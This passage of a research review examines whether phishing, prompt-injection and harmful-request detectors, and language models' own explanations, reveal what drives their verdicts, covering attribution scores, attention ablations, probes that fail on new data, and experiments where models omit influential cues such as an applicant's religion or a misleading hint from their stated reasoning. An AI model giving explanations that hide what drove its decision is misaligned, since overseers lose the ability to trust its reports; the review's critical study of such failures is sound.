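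LIME's ten most influential words for this verdict included "your", "account", "security", "secure", "update" and "app", all of which pushed towards phishing. Several of them come from the advice that makes the email safe to follow. "Official" pushed the other way, but not strongly enough to change the verdict. Sajad U P attributes the error mainly to urgency and account-related warnings. The LIME list supports the account-related part of this explanation, but it doesn't include "immediately", the email's most obviously urgent word. The probability was so close to 0.5 that removing one or two of the account words might have reversed the verdict. Removing them would test their influence more directly than the LIME scores do.

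The word "security" pushed the classification towards phishing here, but towards "legitimate" in the SearchSecurity newsletter. Kuikel and colleagues compared SHAP scores with models' written explanations and also found "security" among the influential words for two Llama models. A word's effect evidently depends on the model, the training data or the surrounding text, so a list of trigger words from one classifier may not apply to another.

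The same DistilBERT model also classified a phishing email as legitimate, with a probability of 0.71. The email was a calm message about a subscription renewal that asked the recipient to review an attached document. Most of the words that LIME lists as pushing towards "legitimate" are ordinary ones such as "the", "we", "this" and "details". These words explain little about the error, which more likely occurred because the email contained nothing alarming.

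Attribution methods seem poor at detecting the effect of something missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the attribution scores could identify the internal features that changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.79 when the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when it deleted a sentiment word.

Sajad U P also ran LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on one threatening email. For a standard DistilBERT model, all three methods ranked "your" first, though it is an unlikely trigger word. But LIME scored "team", "actions" and "to" as evidence against phishing, while integrated gradients scored all three as evidence for it.

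The size of a score can also be misleading. After Sajad U P removed one word from the email and misspelled three others, LIME's score for "your" rose from 0.05 to 0.41, while the model's confidence that the email was phishing fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. This is probably because the original email contained many cues, so deleting any one made little difference and each got a low score. With fewer cues left, each mattered more. A low score can therefore mean either that a word has no influence or that other words would have produced the same verdict without it.

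### Attention maps and interventions

Attention maps seem to offer a more direct view of how a model processes text. Most language models have layers, each with several attention heads. A head sets weights that determine how much information each word's representation takes from the other words, and an attention map shows these weights as a grid.

Li and Liu used such a map to explain why ProtectAI v2 flagged the programmer's harmless question about ignoring a warning. The model gave "ignore" far more weight than any other word. Their own guard, InjecGuard, spread its attention over the whole sentence and classified it correctly. Li and Liu conclude that ProtectAI v2's focus on "ignore" caused the error. This is plausible because removing trigger words prevented more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms in the later experiment by Li and colleagues. The map alone would be weak evidence,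 since an attention head can give a word a large weight and still have little effect on the verdict.

Bobe and colleagues make a stronger claim in the opposite direction, arguing that some attention heads are more than keyword detectors because they have learned the grammar of phishing tactics. They compared attention maps for a legitimate email and for versions with one suspicious feature added. In a threatening version, one head linked "permanent" to "suspension" and "must" to "You". Another head linked "Action Required" in the subject line to the greeting "Dear Valued Customer", and a third linked the word "here" to a numerical web address. The researchers also say that the maps provide a direct causal link between a part of the model and a security feature.

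The maps do not support that causal claim. "Permanent" describes "suspension", and "you" is the subject of "must", so any model that handles English grammar needs to connect each pair. The same head might link "you" and "must" just as strongly in "You must try the soup." The researchers report no maps for harmless sentences with the same grammar, which they would need to show that the head responds to threats. They also report no maps from the model before fine-tuning, which they would need to show that fine-tuning created this behaviour, and no test of whether switching the head off changes the verdict.

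The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly describes attention maps in general as useful for suggesting hypotheses, but says that researchers have to intervene in the model to establish what drives its behaviour.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, carried out such an intervention on GPT-2. They planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the film reviews used for training, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The trained model labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when they contained the "negative" actor's name. For negative reviews, the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%.

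To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in the actor's name and copied activations from one run into the other. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the label. To check this on one trained model, they gave it positive reviews with a neutral name but copied in the activations that the "negative" actor's name had produced along the path they had identified. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the "negative" actor's name was in the text, so this path accounted for more than half of the shortcut's effect.

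Switching off the heads reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the intervention removed most of the shortcut and barely affected the rest of the task. However, the result comes from a small model and a planted name, and Eshuijs and colleagues caution that other heads can compensate for the ones switched off.

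Interventions can also give misleading results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of switching off a single head. One, a common coding shortcut, acts after the model has mixed the heads' outputs, so it does not isolate the intended head. The effects measured this way barely correlated with those from the correct method (0.06), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also recommends comparing each head with matched controls on new data, since switching off almost any part of a model may do some damage.

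### Probes

Probes are attractive as security filters because they reuse activations the main model already computes. If those activations represent harmful intent, a probe, which is a simple classifier, should be able to detect it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless prompts, using the model's activations at the end of each prompt.

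The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they missed most harmful requests from other collections. They flagged between 0% and 31% of those in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. The probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests, although it had scored 99.4% on familiar data.

Random guessing would have flagged about half of these requests, so missing nearly all of them suggests that the probes had learned some other distinction, possibly sentence form. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of instructions, and one of the harmful collections consists of questions. A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would label most of AdvBench's harmful requests harmless, because they are instructions. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the probes still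 ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, so a badly placed threshold could also explain part of the failure.

They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. Accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. As with the email collections, vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes, so a high score is poor evidence that a probe detects intent, though the probes may not use the same words as the naive Bayes classifiers. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, also scored between 94% and 98%, which further suggests that surface features were enough.

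A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about how to make a bomb became one about how to make bread. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless versions without changing their meaning. The table shows the percentage that the probes flagged.

| Probed model | Source of requests | Harmless rewrites | Rephrased harmless rewrites |
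|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Across the collections, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. Trigger words cannot be the main cause, because GPT-4o had removed the harmful words. The flags mostly disappeared when the phrasing changed, so this part of the study shows that the probes relied on sentence form.

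The rewrites may also have resembled the training data too closely. The HarmBench percentages imply that Wang and colleagues tested rewrites of the whole collection, including the requests used to train the probes. A probe could have flagged "how to make bread" because it was nearly identical to a harmful request in the training data. Rephrasing would also remove that resemblance. Testing only rewrites of requests left out of training would settle the question.

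In a separate test of trigger words, the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe questions in *XSTest*. These questions contain alarming words, but they also tend to be short and direct, like many harmful requests. Since the probes were so sensitive to form, some of these false alarms may be due to the questions' structure rather than their vocabulary. Testing the probes on harmless questions with the same structure but no alarming words would show how many.

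A probe can make mistakes that the model itself would not. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B whether prompts were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use this knowledge. But the four collections contain openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts, which a classifier could also tell apart by their vocabulary. The paper does not report how the prompted models did on the harmless rewrites or the *XSTest* questions, where a model that relied on wording would be most likely to fail.

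## Whether a model's own explanation reveals what drove its verdict

An operator can also ask a language model to explain its verdict in plain words. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, consistent if it supports the verdict, and faithful if it names what produced the verdict. An explanation can be plausible and consistent without being faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that language models are especially good at writing plausible reasons, but that these may not be what drove the decision.

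Suppose a model flags an email that threatens to close the recipient's account within 24 hours, and gives the reason "the message creates urgency". That reason is plausible and consistent with the verdict, but at least three processes could have produced it:

- The phrase "within 24 hours" raised the chance of a flag by itself. The model would then probably also flag a harmless notice that the payroll page closes within 24 hours.
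- The model combined the deadline, the threat and the request into a judgement that the sender is applying pressure. It would then pass the payroll notice, but flag a calmly worded version of the same threat.
- The model reacted to something else, such as the sender's address, and then wrote a reason that often accompanies the label "phishing". Removing the deadline would not change the verdict, but correcting the address would.

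The explanation is unfaithful in the third case and ambiguous in the first, because there it describes a reaction to a phrase as if it were a judgement about pressure. Researchers can determine which case applies from the model's verdicts on altered emails, but not from the wording of the explanation.

### Sorting phishing by the action it requests

Eilertsen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4 and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on three prompts, each with and without examples. Only three of the 18 runs by GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Phi-4 exceeded 95% accuracy, although they report accuracy above that level for the larger models. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% to 97%, Claude 89% to 96% and Phi-4 88% to 93%. Qwen never scored above 45%, partly because it often failed to answer in the required format.

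With the third prompt, the models also had to sort phishing emails by what the attacker wanted the recipient to do: follow a link, open an attachment, or use another service such as the telephone. Judging by the published percentages, 43 of the 100 emails were phishing. Adding examples to the prompt raised the number that GPT-4o-mini sorted correctly from 37 to 41, but lowered Claude's from 38 to 34 and Phi-4's from 37 to 33.

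The sorting results are weak evidence for Eilertsen and colleagues' conclusion that the models did more than spot keywords, because keywords may be enough to sort the emails. Their prompt associates the link category with "click here" and the attachment category with downloading. A rule that looked for "click", "attached" and telephone numbers might sort many of the emails correctly, and the researchers did not compare the models with such a rule. A harder test would use emails whose words suggest the wrong category, such as one that tells the recipient not to click any links and to phone a number instead.

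The categories also describe how an attack reaches its victim, which is only part of its intent. A newsletter and a password-stealing email can both contain a request to follow a link. A model could identify the requested action perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it would harm anyone.

Formatting problems left up to a third of Phi-4's and Claude's justifications empty. Eilertsen and colleagues judged the rest to be high quality, and a preliminary check suggested that the stated reasons matched cues in the emails. They left a full analysis of the models' reasoning to later work.

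In one example, the model explains why it flagged an email by citing a request to verify an account through a link and a threat to suspend the account within 24 hours. If the email contains both, the explanation describes the email accurately, but it may still be wrong about what drove the verdict, because the model might have flagged the email without the deadline.

The first prompt asked for the verdict before the justification. Language models produce text in order, so a justification written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, although it may still describe the cause correctly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons can also change the decision. Eilertsen and colleagues asked for a justification in every experiment, so we cannot tell from their results whether doing so changed the verdicts.

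In some detectors, something other than the classifier writes the explanation. Sajad U P, for example, uses a separate language model to turn LIME's word scores into plain sentences, which can be no more faithful than the scores. For one phishing email that demanded immediate action, LIME scored "deletion" and "reset" as evidence against phishing. An explanation that listed account deletion as a warning sign would sound sensible to a security analyst but contradict those scores.

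### Whether the same words influence verdict and explanation

Kuikel and colleagues measured consistency with a score called CC-SHAP. They estimated how much each word of an email influenced the model's verdict, then how much each word influenced its explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ pⱼeⱼ / ( √Σpⱼ² × √Σeⱼ² )

Here pⱼ is the SHAP score of word j for the verdict and eⱼ is its score for the explanation. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

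Suppose the words "password", "verify" and "bank" have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the verdict. If they have the same scores for the explanation, CC-SHAP is 1. If their scores for the explanation are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, CC-SHAP is still 0.76, even though "password" is the most influential word for the verdict and the least influential for the explanation.

Kuikel and colleagues tested three models, before any fine-tuning, on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

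| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two Llama models had very consistent attributions but missed most of the phishing, while Wizard had inconsistent attributions and caught most of it. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. But three models, two of them from the same family, are too few to establish a trade-off, and each recall figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

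The results show that a model can have a high CC-SHAP score and still perform poorly at detection. If a model treats "security" and "protect" as signs of a trustworthy sender, those words may influence both a wrong verdict and the explanation for it. In one example, Llama 2 7B labelled a fake Chase Bank survey legitimate, with a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. Its explanation cited the sender's name, the link and a subject line containing the words "Urgent Security Survey".

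Llama 3 8B and Wizard both recognised that email as phishing and gave similar reasons, including the sender's address and a sense of urgency, but their CC-SHAP scores were 0.900 and 0.285. The score compares the words that influenced the verdict with the words that influenced the explanation. It evidently does not measure whether the stated reasons are the real ones, because a model can be influenced by "bank" while it writes a sentence about urgency.

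A high score could also arise because SHAP hides words, and the gaps may disturb the verdict and the explanation in the same way. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, argue more broadly that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another (cited in Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*).

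### Counting words in explanations

Two studies of phishing websites counted the words that models used in their explanations. In *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the code of 40 websites, shortened to at most 5% or 50% of its original length. Each model returned a verdict, a score from 0 to 10 and a short explanation. The researchers counted words in the explanations associated with phishing, such as "suspicious" and "deceptive", and with legitimate sites, such as "safe" and "trusted".

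The word counts mostly matched the verdicts. Gemma 3 4B, for example, used many phishing-related words in its explanations and labelled almost every website phishing. In a later test on 1,000 websites, it caught 98% of the phishing sites, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 86% of the legitimate ones. An explanation full of words like "suspicious" is therefore consistent with this model's verdict but provides almost no evidence about the website.

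Dolphin 3 8B is an exception because it used more phishing-related language when given the shorter code but flagged websites more often when given the longer code (115 of 200 runs, compared with 65). So a model's word counts may not even agree with its verdicts. Goldenits and colleagues describe counting words as a high-level method that depends on which words they chose. Their prompt also listed common signs of phishing, which the models could have repeated.

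The other study, *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, counted words in a different kind of explanation. It asked models which brand a phishing website was imitating, then sorted 264 words from their answers into six categories. The counts exclude brand names and some terms that appeared in the prompt, which makes them more informative. When GPT-4.1 misidentified the brand in a screenshot, 89% of its explanations contained a word from the "text and language" category. The researchers take this as a sign that the models relied strongly on text.

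The same counts show that a word can appear in an explanation even if the model did not use the corresponding feature. When the models saw only a web address, which has no colours or visual style, 39% of GPT-4.1's explanations for failed identifications and 47% of Qwen's still contained a word about colour or style. Some of these explanations may have noted that such information was missing, and some of the words may have had another meaning.

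The study's finding that requests for data cause false alarms also comes from the models' explanations, which Gemini sorted by the reasons they gave. GPT-4.1 flagged 7 legitimate websites as phishing and Gemini flagged 15, and every explanation cited a request for data. It is reasonable to suspect that these requests caused the errors, but testing this would require removing them and running the models again. The explanations for missed phishing are even less informative. For both models, all 100 sampled explanations cited an absence of phishing signals, which nearly restates the verdict.

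### Changing the input and checking the explanation

An intervention test changes one feature of the input and records whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the feature. If the verdict changes but the explanation doesn't mention the feature, the explanation has left out something that affected the verdict.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on seven models making yes-or-no decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers called a feature an unverbalised bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

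In the loan test, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation would have seemed reasonable to someone who saw only that version.

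Gemma 3 12B and 27B also approved formally written applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points respectively, usually without mentioning tone in their explanations. This result is the most relevant to email, where Bobe and colleagues suspected that a professional style made a spam classifier more likely to accept messages as legitimate. It suggests that wording can affect a model's decision even when its explanation cites only content.

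The 12.4% figure may understate how often Claude disclosed the influence of religion when it mattered. Some decisions probably changed because of random variation or other small differences between the versions, and in those cases religion had no influence to disclose. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a feature as cited even if the model dismissed it as irrelevant, so some of the citations are denials that the feature mattered.

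To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features and to either hide or state that preference. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It can therefore find influences that an explanation conceals, though it misses some.

Models differed greatly in what they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly improve disclosure. In the loan test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unverbalised biases as its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

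### Reasoning text and final answers

Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter final answer, and the two can give different reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

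| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

A person who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The gap between reasoning and final answer varied widely across models. In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answer. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer in only 19.6% of cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which covers the same set of questions, found that training method and model family predicted disclosure better than model size did.

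These percentages are approximate because Young searched for keywords. Words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" counted as mentions of certain hints, but a model could use them for other reasons, especially in reasoning that runs to several thousand words. A paraphrase of the hint would not have counted. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was nothing to disclose. In other work, Young found that the detection method can change the measured disclosure rate by up to 30 percentage points.

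For a phishing filter, the result is a reason to keep the model's reasoning text, if it provides any, because a short justification shown to an analyst may omit a cue that the reasoning text mentions. But a mention does not prove that the cue was decisive, and in about one case in eight, neither text contained a keyword for the hint.

### Counting false claims as well as omissions

If a test checked only for omissions, a model could pass by listing every feature of the email in each explanation. Cheah and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error: leaving out a word that changed the decision, and citing a word that did not. The invented figures below show how a test on 200 emails might turn out.

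| | Explanation cites the inserted word | Explanation does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the verdict | 80 | 20 |
| Word did not change the verdict | 20 | 80 |

Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the word influenced the verdict and whether the explanation mentioned it. In this example it is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100), or 0.6. A model that cited the word every time would disclose all 100 real influences but score zero, because it would cite the word just as often in the other 100 cases.

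Cheah and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on everyday reasoning and on whether one sentence follows from another. In one of their examples, a person stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from a generous motive to a selfish one, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Before training, the correlation between how much a word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was close to zero.

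Training then rewarded the models for citing an inserted word only when it had changed the answer. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If the two kinds of error are equally common, influence and mention matched in about 77% and 70% of cases. This is a large improvement, but many explanations were still unfaithful. The models also wrote shorter explanations after training, which reduces false claims but gives the reader less information.

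The improvement may be partly an artefact, because Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to decide which words were influential and did not update these labels during training. A trained model could score better by changing its decisions to match the old labels, without explaining its decisions any better. The researchers also tested insertions of a user's opinion, and training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. So teaching a model to disclose the effect of "urgent" might not teach it to disclose the effect of a company name.

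Another experiment suggests that a model can have information about its own behaviour without including it in an explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels, the models could predict fairly well whether an inserted word had changed their answer. When asked to explain the same kind of decision, they still often wrote that the word had no effect.

### Using an explanation to predict verdicts

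An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar inputs, and concludes that models' own explanations do. To test a phishing filter this way, observers would see its verdict on one email, with or without the explanation, and predict its verdict on a slightly different email. If the explanation "the message creates urgency" leads them to predict correctly that the filter will pass the same email with the deadline removed, the explanation contains information about the model.

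A more direct approach is to ask the model which change would reverse its verdict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the proposed edit does reverse it, how small the edit is, and whether it involves the evidence that people consider relevant. The edit's size matters because replacing a phishing email with a lunch invitation would also reverse the verdict, but would not show which part of the email mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often changed too much or too little of the text.

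None of these intervention experiments used phishing emails, so their disclosure rates may not apply to email filters, but the method would transfer easily. A tester would compare pairs of emails that differ only in a trigger word and, when the word changes the verdict, check whether the explanation cites it.

Removing one cue at a time can make a faithful explanation look false. If a deadline and a demand for a password are each enough to get a message flagged, removing only the deadline leaves the verdict unchanged, so an explanation that cites urgency seems mistaken even when it is faithful. Testers should therefore remove such cues both separately and together.

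## How the instructions given to a model change which cues it uses

A prompted classifier might flag a message containing "urgent" because its training gave the word too much weight, or because the operator told it to look for urgency. One prompt in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* lists five signs on which models should base their judgement, including an "urgent or manipulative tone" and requests for sensitive information. If a model with this prompt flags a legitimate but urgently worded payroll notice from the IT department, it has done roughly what the operator asked, so the false alarm is weak evidence of how the model would behave with other instructions.

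Instructions can make a model more likely to flag messages in general, as lowering its threshold would. They can also change how much weight the model gives a particular cue, and only this second effect changes its reliance on keywords. Recall alone cannot distinguish the two effects.

### Ten prompts on the same emails

Litvak gave 11 models the 2,000 synthetic PhishNChips emails under ten prompts, for 220,000 verdicts. The models acted as email agents that had to follow or block the link in each email. Six of the prompts describe a general role or attitude. The table shows average results across the models, in percent.

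| Prompt | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security assistant, told to err towards caution | 7 | 57 |
| Productivity assistant, told to separate safe links from phishing | 30 | 30 |
| Workplace assistant, told that colleagues routinely share documents | 37 | 32 |
| Helpful assistant, told not to be overly restrictive | 40 | 36 |
| Minimal task description | 43 | 23 |
| Executive assistant, told to avoid delays | 55 | 26 |

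GPT-4o-mini varied the most across prompts. It missed under 1% of the phishing as a security assistant and 97% as an executive assistant. But as a security assistant, it also blocked about 83% of the legitimate mail. Under the other five prompts, it caught an average of about 20% of the phishing and blocked less than 2% of the legitimate mail. The security prompt mainly made the model block far more mail of both kinds, which is not evidence that it used different cues.

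Compared with the minimal prompt, the executive-assistant prompt led models to miss more phishing and also to block slightly more legitimate mail. They became worse at telling the two apart, so a change in general suspicion does not explain every difference between prompts. The prompts also end with differently worded questions, which may account for some of the differences.

Litvak tested the effect of security wording on two Gemini models by placing it in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, in the user prompt, which delivers each email, or in both. Gemini 3 Flash's recall was 52.8% without the wording, 98.5% with it in the system prompt alone, 67.4% with it in the user prompt alone, and 85.7% with it in both. Litvak reports average effects of 32.0 points for the system prompt and 0.9 for the user prompt. The user prompt still mattered, because security wording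 there raised recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt had none and lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt had some. The published results for this test cover only recall, so the gains could come from the model flagging more emails in general.

### Telling models to rely on one cue

Three other prompts direct the model to one cue, whether the domain in the sender's address (such as example.com) matches the link's domain. The simplest calls a mismatch the most reliable sign of phishing and tells the model to decide "primarily" on that basis. The other two add warnings about deceptive content, and one also tells the model to lean towards blocking. The table compares, in percent, each model's average over the six general prompts with its result under the best of these three.

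| Model | Recall, general | False positives, general | Recall, best targeted | False positives, best targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9 | 70.2 | 90.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7 | 51.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 25.0 | 96.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5 | 11.1 | 96.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 9.8 | 81.9 | 0.6 |
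| Qwen3 235B | 56.6 | 32.8 | 96.9 | 43.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.5 | 32.1 | 85.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 84.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 43.5 | 24.6 | 91.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 15.1 | 93.7 | 3.8 |

With the targeted prompts, recall rose for eight models and the false positive rate fell for nine. The comparison favors these prompts because it sets the best of three against an average of six. The benchmark also favors them, because the two domains match in 98.4% of its legitimate emails, so a model that checks only whether they match will rarely block a legitimate email.

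Litvak also reports that narrow instructions can harm models that already detect phishing well. With the simplest matching prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell by 19.2 points, from 94.6% to 75.4%. GPT-5.2 lost 9.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.7. Litvak attributes these drops to the models relying on one signal instead of weighing several.

Haiku's loss of recall looks worse than it is, because under the general prompts it also blocked 81.2% of legitimate mail. Under the matching prompt it blocked about 2.6%, so the gap between its recall and its false positive rate grew from 13 percentage points to 73. Much of the recall may have been lost because Haiku stopped blocking mail indiscriminately, so better evidence is needed to show that the models had narrowed their reasoning.

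### When the cue points the wrong way

The evidence comes from 73 phishing emails in the benchmark for which the sender-link cue wrongly suggests that the email is safe. Models caught 81.2% of these on average with the minimal prompt, compared with 43.1% with the simplest matching prompt. On the other phishing emails, the matching prompt raised recall from 54.9% to 84.6%. If the prompt had only changed how suspicious the models were overall, recall would have moved in the same direction for both groups, so it must have changed which cues they used.

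These 73 emails avoid urgent language, so the 81.2% is also evidence that models with a minimal prompt did not need alarming words to block them. They may instead have reacted to the links, which also differ from those in the other phishing emails.

Litvak gave two of the models another 100 legitimate emails in which the sender and link domains differ, as when a colleague shares a document through an outside service. These emails allow a four-cell test that uses the sender-link cue instead of trigger words. The table shows the percentage of emails that GPT-4o-mini blocked under the matching prompt.

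| | Cue points to phishing | Cue points to safety | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98.7 | 30.1 | 69 points |
| Legitimate | 72.0 | 3.8 | 68 points |
| Effect of intent | 27 points | 26 points | |

The cue affected the verdict more than twice as much as intent did. Grok 4.1 Fast did even worse, blocking 89% of the legitimate emails with mismatched domains but only 77.3% of the phishing emails for which the cue was correct. The four groups contain different emails, so differences other than the cue and intent may account for part of these effects.

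Not every model relied so heavily on the cue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 65.8% of the 73 misleading emails while blocking only 4.6% of legitimate mail, so it must have still used other evidence. Qwen3 caught 94.5% and DeepSeek 78.1%. Litvak credits such models with reasoning over several signals, which may be partly true, but these two may also have caught the misleading emails partly because they blocked so much mail overall. DeepSeek blocked 25.1% of legitimate mail under this prompt, and Qwen3 blocked 43.3% even under its best targeted prompt.

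Litvak then examined the 457 responses in which a model let one of these emails through. An automated keyword search of the 281 that were long enough to contain some reasoning found that 98% cited the match between sender and link. In about a tenth, the model noticed something suspicious but set it aside because the domains matched. Litvak concludes that the models followed the instruction faithfully, but that the instruction was wrong because a match does not mean an email is safe.

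The 98% figure is doubtful. In the paper's own breakdown, 65% of responses cite domain consistency, and the search terms included "no red flags", which need not refer to domains. A model may also repeat the criterion from its prompt without having used it. But the changes in verdicts also support the conclusion, so it does not depend on the responses.

So an operator can make a model rely on a single cue when it would otherwise use several. The cue here was a relation between two addresses, not a word. A prompt that names urgency might make a model rely on keywords in the same way, but PhishNChips does not test this.

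The tenth prompt instructs models to check the domains but lets them override a match if something else looks wrong. It instructs them to consider whether the domain is well known, whether the email requests credentials, payments or urgent clicks, and whether the context is plausible. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails rose from 30.1% to 76.7%, while its false positive rate rose only from 3.8% to 8.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall rose from 63.0% to 95.9%, but its false positive rate rose from about 2.6% to 67.6%.

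Litvak attributes Haiku's false alarms to a built-in tendency to exaggerate security instructions. Urgency and credential requests cannot have caused them, because the benchmark's legitimate mail contains neither. Haiku may have become more likely to flag any email, or it may have treated unfamiliar domains as a warning sign.

### Lists of warning signs

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* comes closer to testing word cues. It compares three prompts: the one that lists five criteria, a minimal one that only asks for a label, and a step-by-step one. The test set has 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails. Each cell gives precision (the share of flags that are correct) and then recall, both in percent.

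| Model | Listed criteria | Minimal | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3 / 87.5 | 76.0 / 100 | 71.4 / 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.4 / 100 | 84.2 / 80.0 | 76.5 / 100 |
| Grok-3 | 34.3 / 97.5 | 71.4 / 65.0 | 69.0 / 72.5 |

The published F1 scores average 0.657 for the listed criteria, 0.793 for the minimal prompt and 0.773 for the step-by-step prompt. However, Grok-3's published F1 scores do not match its precision and recall. Recalculating all nine scores gives averages of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.80. The listed criteria still score lowest, but the minimal prompt no longer scores higher than the step-by-step prompt.

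All three models had their lowest precision with the prompt that listed criteria. Their figures imply that Grok-3 flagged about 37 of the 180 legitimate emails with that prompt and about 5 with the minimal one, compared with about 13 and 6 for GPT-4o and about 9 and 3 for Claude.

This pattern is what we would expect if the prompt made the models rely on keywords, but a greater tendency to flag any email could explain most of it. Claude and Grok-3 also caught more phishing with the listed criteria, which fits that explanation. GPT-4o caught less, but only by two or three emails.

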